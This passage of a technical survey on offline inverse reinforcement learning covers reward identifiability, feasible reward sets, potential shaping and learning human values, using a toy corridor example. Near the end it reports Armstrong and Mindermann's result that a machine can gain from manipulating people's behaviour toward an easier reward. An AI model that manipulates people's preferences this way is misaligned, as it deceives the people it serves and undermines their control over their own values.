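CLARE's scores on HalfCheetah are far below those that Yue and colleagues reported. Zeng and colleagues explain that, when demonstrations are few and the log is large, CLARE matches the behaviour in all the data. The corridor example shows how its weights could cause that. But Yue and colleagues also tested CLARE with 2,000 expert steps and 50,000 medium ones, and it still scored 4,754 on HalfCheetah, so the size of the log may not fully explain the low scores.

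Zeng and colleagues also used the reward learned from a medium-expert dataset to label a different dataset for the same robot. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning on those labels did about as well as running their full method on the second dataset. The reward was therefore reusable across datasets, though the robot's physics also stayed the same.

### Replacing the alternation with one loss

Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In a well-known example by Rust, a maintenance manager decides each month whether to replace a bus engine, and the economist infers the costs behind the decisions. Economists model inconsistent choices by adding a random shock to the reward of each action. With the usual distribution for the shock, this gives exactly the equations of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

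π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ] and V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, use these equations to learn Q directly. They assume that in every state there is an anchor action, a_s, whose reward is already known. Their loss has two parts:

E over the expert's data of [ −log π_Q(a|s) ] + E over the expert's anchor actions of [ ( r(s, a_s) + γ E[ V_Q(s′) ] − Q(s, a_s) )² ]

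The first part is behaviour cloning. It determines how much better one action is than another in the same state, but adding a constant to every Q in a state doesn't change this part. The second part determines that constant. Subtracting γ E[ V_Q(s′) ] from Q then gives the reward of every action. The method doesn't need a model of the environment or a policy trained for each candidate reward, but it trains an auxiliary network alongside Q to estimate the squared term correctly.

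The corridor example shows how much the anchor matters. Suppose an expert in the Hall enters the Goal 90% of the time, waits 9% and enters the Trap 1%, and that nothing after reaching the Goal has any value. If waiting has a reward of 0, these choices imply that V(Hall) is 12.0 and that entering the Goal has a reward of 11.9. If waiting has a reward of −1, V(Hall) is 7.0 and entering the Goal has a reward of 6.9. For the same behaviour, lowering the assumed reward for waiting by 1 lowers both values by 5, which is 1/(1 − γ).

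Kang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the correct Q-function even when the reward isn't linear, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples. The proof requires knowing the anchor's true reward. On the bus-engine problem and a version with a much larger state space, the method matched or beat existing ones. They also criticise methods that match visits, including CLARE and IQ-Learn, because the Q-functions these produce need not satisfy the equations above, which makes any reward calculated from them unreliable.

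*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) begins with an even simpler observation. The reward r(s, a) = log π(a|s) always explains the behaviour perfectly, because with this reward every V is zero and the equations give back π. Anyone who has cloned the expert therefore already has one valid reward. The paper's method, GenPQR, turns it into the reward that meets a chosen condition:

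1. Estimate π from the expert's choices, which is a classification problem.
2. Choose a reference distribution over actions, μ(a|s), and a number g(s) for each state, and require the reward to average g(s) under μ.
3. Treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward and estimate the long-run value of following μ, which is a series of regressions.
4. Subtract each state's average value under μ from the value of each action, and add g(s).

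An anchor action is the special case in which μ always picks that action. When no action has a known reward, an analyst could, for example, require the rewards in each state to average zero. In medicine, g could come from a separate dataset of patients' outcomes under standard care. GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, a predecessor that relies on a single anchor action, and it stayed accurate as the number of actions grew.

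The paper also proves that if the environment and the discount stay the same, all these rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies. The choice of condition therefore doesn't affect comparisons between policies, and log π is good enough for making them. The condition matters when someone changes the dynamics or the discount, or wants to interpret the reward itself.

Both methods assume that a single decision-maker produced the choices, so they can't use a log of unknown quality in the classification step. If we treated all six corridor recordings as one person's choices, entering the Trap would appear to be the most valuable action in the Hall, because people did it three times out of six. The log's transitions could still be useful in GenPQR's regressions, since the result of an action doesn't depend on who takes it.

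The classification step may also need more than a few demonstrations. The analysis of GenPQR requires every action to have a positive probability in every state, but the corridor's expert never waits, so log π is minus infinity for waiting. Even with a less consistent expert, the reward of a rare action depends on the logarithm of a small probability. Estimating the probability of entering the Trap as 0.1% instead of 1% would lower that action's reward by 2.3, and a handful of recordings is not enough to distinguish the two probabilities.

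## Why the data do not determine the reward

Many rewards fit an expert's policy, even when the policy is known exactly. Some represent different aims that lead to the same behaviour, and others move reward from one step to another without changing any decision. More recordings would therefore give better estimates of how often the expert takes a rare action, but they would not determine the expert's reward. The two datasets also leave out some states and actions, and a reward learned from a discriminator depends on what the logged data contain.

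### All the rewards that fit

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the rewards under which a known policy is optimal. Suppose that the reward R depends only on the current state, and number the actions so that the expert takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ and P_a be the tables of transition probabilities for action 1 and for some other action a, and let V be the expert's expected return from each state. The agent receives the current state's reward whatever it does next, so action 1 is best if it leads to the most valuable next states, P₁V ≥ P_aV. Since V = R + γP₁V, the condition is

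(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a

where I is the identity matrix. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives the comparison of next states in a few lines.

The corridor pays for the state that a move lands in, but the same reasoning applies. In the Hall, going on to the Goal earns 1.8 r(Goal), waiting forever earns 5 r(Hall), and entering the Trap earns 5 r(Trap). At Start, the expert's route earns r(Hall) + 1.44 r(Goal) and waiting forever earns 5 r(Start). The expert's route is therefore optimal if

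- r(Hall) ≤ 0.36 r(Goal)
- r(Trap) ≤ 0.36 r(Goal)
- r(Start) ≤ 0.2 r(Hall) + 0.288 r(Goal)

The rewards that meet these conditions make up the feasible reward set. It contains the true reward, every positive multiple of it, and the all-zero reward, which turns each inequality into 0 ≤ 0.

A reward of −1 at every step also fits. The expert's route then earns a total reward of −2.44, while waiting or falling into the Trap earns −5. Under this reward, the expert doesn't value the Goal and goes there only because the task ends there. The demonstration S, H, G, G is the same under both rewards, so even a thousand copies of it would not distinguish them.

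The PU loss with η = 0.2 and TGR with t₀ = 2 both give rewards in the feasible set, but the plain discriminator's reward is outside it. If the goal is only to recover the expert's policy, any reward in the set that makes this policy strictly better than the alternatives is enough.

A reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal always exists, and finding one can be trivial. For example, the reward can be 0 for the expert's action in each state and −1 for any other action. But this reward only encodes what the expert did, so it gives no guidance in states the expert never visited.

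### Moving reward between steps

Some reward functions in the feasible set differ only in when they give reward. Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs in this practice to the form of the added reward. The safe form, potential shaping, uses a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for every move.

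In the corridor, let Φ be 2 in the Hall and 0 everywhere else, including after the task ends.

| Move | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Hall | 0 | 0.8 × 2 − 0 = 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Waiting in the Hall | 0 | 0.8 × 2 − 2 = −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Hall to Goal | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
| Hall to Trap | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| Staying at the Goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reward for entering the Hall from Start rises by 1.6, but every policy's return from the Hall falls by 2. Going on to the Goal is now worth −0.2 instead of 1.8, entering the Trap is worth −2 instead of 0, and waiting forever is worth −0.4 / 0.2 = −2 instead of 0. The choices keep the same order. From Start, the gain and the discounted loss cancel, because 1.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 0, so the expert's route is still worth 1.44.

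The shaped reward is positive for entering the Hall and negative for entering the Goal, so a person who read it as a list of the expert's likes and dislikes would get them backwards.

The penalty for leaving the Hall is essential. Suppose the agent could walk back from the Hall to Start, and a designer gave a bonus of 1.6 for entering the Hall but left out the penalty. Walking back and forth forever would earn 1.6 / (1 − 0.64) = 4.44, compared with 3.04 for entering the Hall once and going on to the Goal. The potential must also be zero when an episode ends. Otherwise, an agent that was in the Hall when a time limit expired would keep the bonus without receiving the penalty.

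*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. In a particular environment, many other changes also preserve them, such as lowering the Trap's reward in the corridor.

### What an inconsistent expert reveals

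An expert who sometimes makes mistakes gives more information about the reward than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out exactly how much this information narrows the set of possible rewards. They use the maximum-entropy model, in which a number λ sets how random the expert is. They assume the observer knows λ, the discount, the environment's dynamics and the probability that the expert takes each action in each state.

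Even then, for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed policy π, and v is the expert's long-run value under that reward. No other rewards produce π. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, so the formula describes one reward, λ log π, and all its shaped versions. GenPQR starts from the same log π and needs an extra condition for this reason.

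Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The corridor has seven state-action pairs, two at Start, three in the Hall and one each at the Goal and the Trap, so a reward consists of seven numbers. The expert's action probabilities supply only three independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. Four numbers remain free, one value of v for each state.

In the Hall, the expert enters the Goal 90% of the time, waits 9% and enters the Trap 1%. The table shows three rewards that produce these choices when λ = 1.

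| Choice of v | Enter the Goal | Wait | Enter the Trap | Each later step in the Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | −0.11 | −2.41 | −4.61 | 0 |
| 12.04 in the Hall, 0 elsewhere | 11.93 | 0 | 7.43 | 0 |
| 50 in the Trap, 0 elsewhere | −0.11 | −2.41 | −44.61 | 10 |

In the second row, entering the Trap gives a reward of 7.43 and waiting gives none, but the expert waits nine times as often as it enters the Trap because waiting preserves the chance of a large reward at the Goal. In the third row, the expert receives a positive reward at every step in the Trap but a large penalty for entering it. Cao and colleagues explain that, in general, behaviour reveals the total of immediate and future reward, and the observer has to separate the two.

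### A second environment or a second discount

Observing behaviour under the same reward but a different discount can distinguish the rewards in the table. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward. With the first reward, it would still enter the Goal 90% of the time, wait 9% and enter the Trap 1%. With the second, it would enter the Goal 98.9% of the time and the Trap 1.1%, and would wait less than once in 100,000 visits. With the third, it would enter the Goal 91% of the time, wait 9% and practically never enter the Trap.

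Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward but different discounts or dynamics determine the reward up to an added constant, as long as the two situations differ enough. The formula gives a family of possible rewards for each agent, and the true reward has to belong to both families. The situations differ enough if the equation

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)], for every state and action

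holds only when w or w̃ is constant. The symbols with a tilde refer to the second agent's situation.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this in terms of shaping. The observer cannot determine the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward. For example, the corridor's true reward is 1 for entering the Goal and 1 for staying there. Setting Φ to 1 at the Goal changes these values to 1.8 and 0. Observing a second corridor in which the door at Start sticks half the time would not distinguish the two rewards, because nothing around the Goal changes. Changing the discount to 0.5 would, since entering the Goal would then be worth 1.5 under the first reward and 1.8 under the second.

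The leftover constant is harmless if the task never ends, as this theorem assumes, but it matters in the corridor, where the task can end. Adding 1 to every step while the task lasts gives the Hall a reward of 1 and the Goal a reward of 2, so the agent earns 5 by waiting forever and 3.6 by finishing. The constant makes no difference only if the agent also receives it after the task ends.

Two similar environments help very little in practice. The observer has to solve a system of linear equations for the reward, and if the environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated action probabilities cause large errors in the reward. The theorem also requires an estimated probability for every action in every state, which a few demonstrations would not supply even in a single environment.

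A deadline can sometimes substitute for a second environment. An agent has less future to consider as its moves run out, so the change in its choices helps to separate immediate from future reward. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices determine the reward up to a constant if the reward function does not change over time, the observer knows the terminal reward, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. In the corridor, a deadline of four moves would be enough. But the observer would need to know the action probabilities for each number of moves left, which takes many recordings.

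If the reward can change from step to step, a finite horizon is no longer enough to determine it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for both discrete and continuous states and actions. With a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, the expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes at states and actions that the optimal policy never reaches.

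### Where the expert never went

The expert never entered the Trap, so the demonstration only puts an upper limit on the Trap's reward. With rewards of 1 at the Goal and 0 in the Hall, any Trap reward up to 0.36 is feasible, so the Trap could be anything from mildly pleasant to catastrophic. The plain discriminator gives the Trap the lowest score because it occurs in the log and not in the demonstration. It would give the same score to a harmless storeroom that some people in the log visited and the expert had no reason to enter.

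This matters on the slippery floor, where one in five attempts to enter the Goal ends in the Trap. An attempt is worth 1.44 + r(Trap) and waiting is worth 0, so the agent should try if the Trap's reward is above −1.44 and wait if it is below. The demonstration is consistent with a reward on either side of that threshold. The PU score for the Trap is 0, so a learner that uses it as the reward will try, while one that uses the log density ratio, which is minus infinity, never will. Both rewards are computed from the same two datasets, which don't show how much the expert would mind the Trap, so the decision depends on which formula the designer picked.

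The data do not constrain the reward at a state that appears in neither dataset. A pessimistic policy algorithm may keep the agent away from such a state, but this does not show what the expert wants.

### The feasible set from a fixed log

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) estimates the whole feasible set of rewards from two datasets and leaves the choice of a single reward until later. One dataset comes from an expert who always takes the same action in a given situation, and the other comes from a different policy. The paper uses the second dataset only to learn where actions lead, so it doesn't matter how well that policy performs.

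An earlier definition of the feasible set required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. If the Trap contained two buttons, applying that definition would require knowing which one the expert would press, but demonstrations can't show this because the expert never enters the Trap. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert's policy achieve the highest return from the starting distribution, so their definition doesn't depend on what the expert would do in states it never reaches.

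Even this smaller requirement runs into missing data. To check whether a reward is feasible, the learner has to compare the expert's actions with the alternatives, and this means knowing where the alternatives lead. If an action never occurs in the log, infinitely many recordings from the same policy will not show where it leads. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set is not learnable in this situation, and propose two sets that are:

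- the sub-feasible set, which contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every environment consistent with the data;
- the super-feasible set, which contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such environment.

The true feasible set lies between them, and no tighter pair is learnable from the same data.

Suppose the Hall has a side door that nobody in either dataset has opened, and a candidate reward assigns x to opening it but otherwise matches the true reward. Going to the Goal is worth 1.8. In the best case, the door leads straight back to the Hall, and opening it is worth x + 0.8 × 1.8 = x + 1.44. In the worst case, it leads to the Trap and is worth only x.

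| Payment for opening the door | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 0.36 | The reward is feasible wherever the door leads |
| 0.36 < x ≤ 1.8 | It depends on where the door leads |
| x > 1.8 | The reward is infeasible wherever the door leads |

(Lazzati and colleagues use a fixed number of steps without a discount, but the principle is the same.)

Demonstrations alone give a much poorer result. Lazzati and colleagues prove that without any information about other actions, every reward in the sub-feasible set must assign the expert's action at least as much as any alternative in the same state. The set therefore excludes any reward under which the expert gives up a larger immediate gain for a larger total. Suppose that entering the Trap gives 1.5 at once and nothing afterwards, while entering the Goal gives 1 and then another 1, a discounted total of 1.8. The expert chooses the Goal, but the learner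 can be sure that this reward is feasible only if the log shows that the Trap has no exit. Without the log, learning a reward becomes much like cloning, because the learner can attribute the expert's choices only to their immediate rewards.

### Algorithms with guarantees

IRLO, the first of two algorithms by Lazzati and colleagues, records the expert's action in each state and treats the observed frequency of each next state after a logged action as its true probability. It checks any candidate reward by computing the highest and lowest value of each action across all environments that agree with the data. It doesn't list the rewards in either set because there are infinitely many. The computation time grows with H S² A, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

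With limited data, the estimated proportions are slightly wrong, and IRLO may put an infeasible reward in the set that is supposed to be safe. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, allows for this:

1. Put a margin of error around the estimated dynamics of every logged action, wider where there are fewer examples.
2. Keep a reward in the lower set only if the expert's actions win even when the dynamics within the margin favour the alternatives.
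3. Remove a reward from the upper set only if the expert's actions lose even when the dynamics within the margin favour them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true feasible set then lies between the two. PIRLO therefore sorts candidate rewards into feasible, infeasible and undecided. Lazzati and colleagues proposed using it to check the output of other algorithms, and applied it to recordings of highway driving with several human-interpretable rewards.

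The number of expert episodes needed doesn't depend on the desired accuracy, ε. The demonstrations only have to include every state that the expert reaches, because one visit to a state shows which action the expert takes there. If the rarest such state occurs in 1% of episodes, about 300 demonstrations will include it with 95% probability. ORIL's robot-arm experiments used between 161 and 298 demonstrations.

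The log has to be larger because the dynamics are random. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of logged episodes that IRLO needs grows as

H³ · Z · ln(1/δ) · (ln(1/δ) + S_max) / ε²

plus enough episodes to see every action that the logging policy can take. Z counts the combinations of state, action and time step that this policy can reach, and S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one time step. PIRLO needs an additional

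H⁶ · ln(1/δ) · (ln(1/δ) + S_max) / (ρ_min · ε²)

where ρ_min is the probability with which the logging policy makes the rarest of the expert's moves. A log that seldom follows the expert's route makes this term large.

These results show that the amount of data needed grows polynomially, not exponentially, but the bounds are too large to guide how much data to collect for a robot. With episodes of H = 400 steps, the factor H⁶ alone is about 4 × 10¹⁵. Lazzati and colleagues did not derive lower bounds, so a better analysis might reduce the exponents. Their algorithms also need a finite list of states, which camera images do not provide.

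### A reward that changes with the log

A better log gives PIRLO more information about the environment and so shrinks the undecided region, but it changes the reward itself for a discriminator. The table gives the scores of the Hall and the Goal, in that order, as the proportion of successes in the corridor's log rises. The last word in each cell is the best choice in the Hall when there is no time limit. In the middle column, the one failure is S, H, T, T.

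| Reward | 1 success in 5 | 4 successes in 5 | 5 successes in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain discriminator | 0.45, 0.83: wait | 0.50, 0.56: wait | 0.50, 0.50: wait |
| PU loss with the true η | 0.17, 1: go | 0.80, 1: wait | 1, 1: wait |
| Log density ratio | −0.18, 1.61: go | 0, 0.22: go | 0, 0: either |
| TGR, t₀ = 2 | 0, 0.91: go | 0, 0.71: go | 0, 0.67: go |

The expert, the corridor and the true reward are the same in every column. In the last column, the log ratio equals the all-zero reward everywhere the expert goes.

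The PU result is more surprising, because the loss uses the correct η and does not treat any success as a failure. In the better log, 80% of visits to the Hall belong to a successful episode, so the Hall's score of 0.80 is accurate. But it is a poor reward, because a learner can collect it repeatedly by staying in the Hall. A good classifier of successful behaviour can therefore give a reward outside the feasible set.

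A change in the log is harmless if the learner will act in the same environment, on the same task, and the reward stays in the part of the feasible set where only the expert's policy is best. TGR meets this condition in all three columns. DICE methods can work even with the all-zero reward, because their penalty for straying from the log cancels the log's influence on the reward. This cancellation protects only the resulting policy. Someone who takes the log ratio out of the objective and uses it elsewhere loses the penalty, so the log's influence remains.

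Xu and Denil note that methods such as GAIL use the discriminator's reward only for imitation, and that it is not meant to recover the environment's reward.

### The jammed door

How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on how someone will use the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general method for judging this. It lists the changes to a reward that leave a given kind of data unchanged, such as the expert's action probabilities, and the changes that leave a given result unchanged, such as the set of optimal policies. If every change that preserves the data also preserves the result, the ambiguity is harmless for that use. Combining several sources of data helps because the only changes that remain undetectable are those that leave all the sources unchanged.

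By this test, potential shaping is harmless when the learner trains a policy in the environment where the expert acted. It can be harmful when the dynamics change, depending on how the learner stores the reward. Suppose the learner has stored the shaped corridor reward as one number for each state and action, and the door from Start to the Hall then jams. Each attempt to enter still gives a reward of 1.6, although the agent stays at Start, so pushing at the door forever gives a discounted return of 1.6 / 0.2 = 8. If somebody opens a side passage that reaches the Goal in two moves, taking it gives a return of only 1.44, so the agent keeps pushing at the door. Under the true reward, pushing would give no reward and the agent would take the passage.

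Storing the reward as a function of the states before and after each move prevents this failure. A failed attempt begins and ends at Start, so the shaping term is 0.8 × 0 − 0 = 0. In this form, potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in any environment with the same discount. The formula by Cao and colleagues instead averages over the next states of one environment, so its rewards depend on that environment's dynamics.

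Using log π as the reward fails for a similar reason. If the expert always enters the Hall, pushing at the door has a reward of 0 and waiting has minus infinity, so the learner keeps pushing whether or not the door opens. ORIL avoids this failure because it rewards the state a step leads to, but its scores still depend on how often each state appears in the log.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

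One reply is to learn a reward that depends on the state alone, so that an agent at Start cannot earn anything for trying to reach the Hall. Fu and colleagues took this approach in 2018 in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, an online relative of GAIL. Their discriminator contains the expression

g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state and both g and h are learned. The terms in h can absorb a potential, which leaves g as the reward to use in a new environment.

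This works only under certain conditions. Cao and colleagues found that the original statement was unclear about the role of actions and, on some readings, insufficient. In their corrected version, the expert must follow the maximum-entropy model, and the true reward must depend only on the state. The environment must either be deterministic or offer at least as many independent actions in each state as there are possible next states. All the states must also be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if an agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state by choosing different actions.

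Links matter because a choice between two next states reveals how much better one is than the other. At Start, the agent can stay or enter the Hall, which links those two states. In the Hall, it can stay or enter the Goal or the Trap, which links those three. If the agent could never stay in place, every route would go straight from Start to the Hall, and no choice would link those two states. Adding 8 to the reward at Start and subtracting 10 from the reward in the Hall would then change no decision, because the two changes cancel after discounting (8 − 0.8 × 10 = 0). If staying later became possible, an agent with the altered reward might stay at Start to collect the extra 8.

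The assumption that the true reward depends only on the state can also be wrong. If a driver dislikes braking hard as well as being in certain places, there may be no state-only reward that explains the driving. An observer who knows the driver's action probabilities can test whether such a reward exists by checking whether a set of equations, usually with more equations than unknowns, has a solution. If it has no exact solution, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the closest approximate one, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

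The end of a task causes a further problem. Only one action leads from the Goal to the end, so the state after the end is not linked to the others. Take the inconsistent expert in the Hall again, and suppose that the agent receives a reward for each step it spends in a state and nothing after the task ends. Two state-only rewards that fit are:

| | Hall | Goal | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | −1.86 | 5.62 | 0 |
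| Second reward | −3.86 | −4.38 | −2 |

The second reward subtracts 2 at every step and another 8 at the Goal. The 8 offsets the later penalties that the agent avoids by finishing. The expert goes to the Goal under the first reward because being there is good, and under the second because the task ends there. If reaching the Goal no longer ended the task, an agent maximising the first reward would still go there, but an agent maximising the second would choose the Trap.

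## Learning human values from behaviour

The corridor has a true reward, so anyone can check a learned reward against it. Nobody has such a reference for what people value, but learning human values from behaviour is one of the main hopes for inverse reinforcement learning. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper that gave inverse reinforcement learning its standard form, is a leading advocate of machines that learn what people want from their behaviour instead of pursuing an objective written in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this as one way to solve the value alignment problem, the problem of getting machines to act in line with human values. They add that copying people's behaviour might not be enough, because the machine may have to outperform people, work in new environments, or be open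 to inspection.

The data available for learning human values would look much like D_E and D_U. Records of how people drive, shop, treat patients and talk to each other are plentiful, but their quality is mixed and almost none are labelled. Someone can pick out a small set as examples of good conduct, which serves as D_E, and leave the rest as D_U.

### Who counts as an expert

In several of the robotics experiments, researchers used the true return to decide which episodes could become demonstrations. No such measure exists for human values, so choosing the experts is itself a value judgement. A car company that picks its fastest drivers as experts will learn a different reward function from one that picks its most patient drivers, even from the same driving log.

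The learner cannot check whether the demonstrations were well chosen. If somebody picks S, H, T, T as the corridor's demonstration, the plain discriminator scores the Trap 0.71 and the Goal 0. With the PU loss, the Trap scores 1 if η is 0.4, the largest value that the state frequencies allow. Training runs as smoothly as before, because neither loss measures how good the demonstrations are. Testing on held-out demonstrations would not reveal the mistake either, because the same person would have chosen them.

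The choice of demonstrations also affects people whose good behaviour the chooser overlooked, because the learner treats their behaviour in the log as false negatives. A PU loss doesn't fully correct for this, because one person's favourites are not a random sample of good behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, acknowledge the wider problem that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

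### A planner and a reward

Even if everyone agreed on who the experts are, the experts' behaviour would reflect their mistakes as well as their values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes people act nearly optimally might conclude that the student wanted to finish late.

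Armstrong and Mindermann separate the two influences with a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the machine already has the exact policy π, so a lack of data doesn't cause the difficulty.

Any reward at all can be part of a pair that fits, because some planner turns it into π. These four pairs fit an expert who always takes the quickest route to the Goal:

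| Planner | Reward | What a competent machine would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: maximises the return | 1 at the Goal | Go to the Goal |
| Anti-rational: minimises the return | −1 at the Goal | Avoid the Goal |
| Indifferent: outputs π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Greedy: maximises the immediate reward | 0 for the expert's actions, −1 for others | Copy the expert |

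Observing an expert in a second environment can narrow down the reward if the expert is known to be rational, but it doesn't help when the planner, which maps rewards to behaviour, is also unknown. An anti-rational planner with the opposite reward produces the same behaviour as the rational one in every environment, and an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, can produce whatever the person does in any environment.

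A machine that doesn't know which pair is right can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Its regret is the return it loses by not following the best policy. For any policy π, compare a reward R with its opposite:

regret under R + regret under −R = (best return − J(π)) + (J(π) − worst return) = best return − worst return

All the returns on the right are measured under R. The two regrets add up to the range of possible returns, so at least one is half that range or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work on corrupted rewards and conclude that the machine always risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

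### Why simplicity does not settle it

The usual way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, and this takes very little code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
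2. Building the indifferent pair or the greedy pair from the policy also takes very little code. Both are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes little code too. A sensible pair and its opposite are therefore about equally complex.

They also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible pair is much more complex than the indifferent and greedy ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to reproduce such differences.

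The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic operations in their argument have short programs. Including a program's running time in the measure of complexity doesn't change the conclusion.

The opposite pair is the most worrying case because it doesn't depend on the conjecture, and a machine that adopted its reward would work against the person. A machine that adopted the greedy pair's reward would only copy the person, including their mistakes.

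### What could settle it

A weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, is enough to rule out the opposite pair. But behaviour alone can't establish that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people must share some of them, since people often agree about each other's motives and mistakes. They hope that a small set of normative assumptions will allow a machine to learn the rest from data.

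Evidence other than behaviour can also help. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to please him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. The two rewards are opposites, but both explain the call. Someone who could inspect Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell which reward is right, if they knew what the parts of the procedure stood for.

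Asking Alice is easier, but people's reports are not fully reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's accounts of their values depended on the order of the questions, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Still, even an imprecise report can distinguish a reward from its opposite. Using reports this way only requires the normative assumption that people usually tell roughly the truth about what they want.

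Behaviour may also reflect the influence of machines. If manipulative advertising makes people buy a product, a system that learns from purchases may infer that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine can gain, by its own estimate, from changing people's behaviour to suit a reward that is easier to satisfy, even if it assigns a low probability to that reward being the right one.

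### Learning the bias across tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The same behaviour could still come from someone with the opposite rewards who plans to minimise them, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks.

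Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. When some rewards are known, they train the network on those tasks and then hold it fixed while searching for the rewards that best explain the behaviour in the other tasks. When none are known, they first train the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and then adjust the network and the rewards together.

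The tests used 8,000 randomly generated grid worlds and 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some were overconfident or underconfident about risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half also acted with random noise. The table shows how much of the possible true reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over all 12 kinds of demonstrator.

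| How the learner models the demonstrator | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumes a noisily optimal demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the bias therefore helped, but only with an extra assumption to start from. Shah and colleagues add that a neural network is an inaccurate planner, and that this inaccuracy reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. Their full results are more mixed. An exact planning algorithm did better than the learned planners on all six demonstrators without noise, but averaged only 71.9% overall because it did badly on most of the noisy ones. The experiments included no human behaviour, and real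 people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Wrong models of the person

Most methods assume a fixed model of how people act, and the model will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless under two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

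| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; even a correct model doesn't guarantee the ranking |
| Noisily optimal | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong entropy weight, and others with no simple description | A wrong entropy weight |

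If only the best policy matters, the noisily optimal model can thus work even when people often make mistakes. For example, if a person in the Hall enters the Goal 50% of the time, enters the Trap 30% of the time and waits 20% of the time, the learner would still find the right policy. But the model fails if a bias makes a worse action the most common one, as with a student who habitually starts too late.

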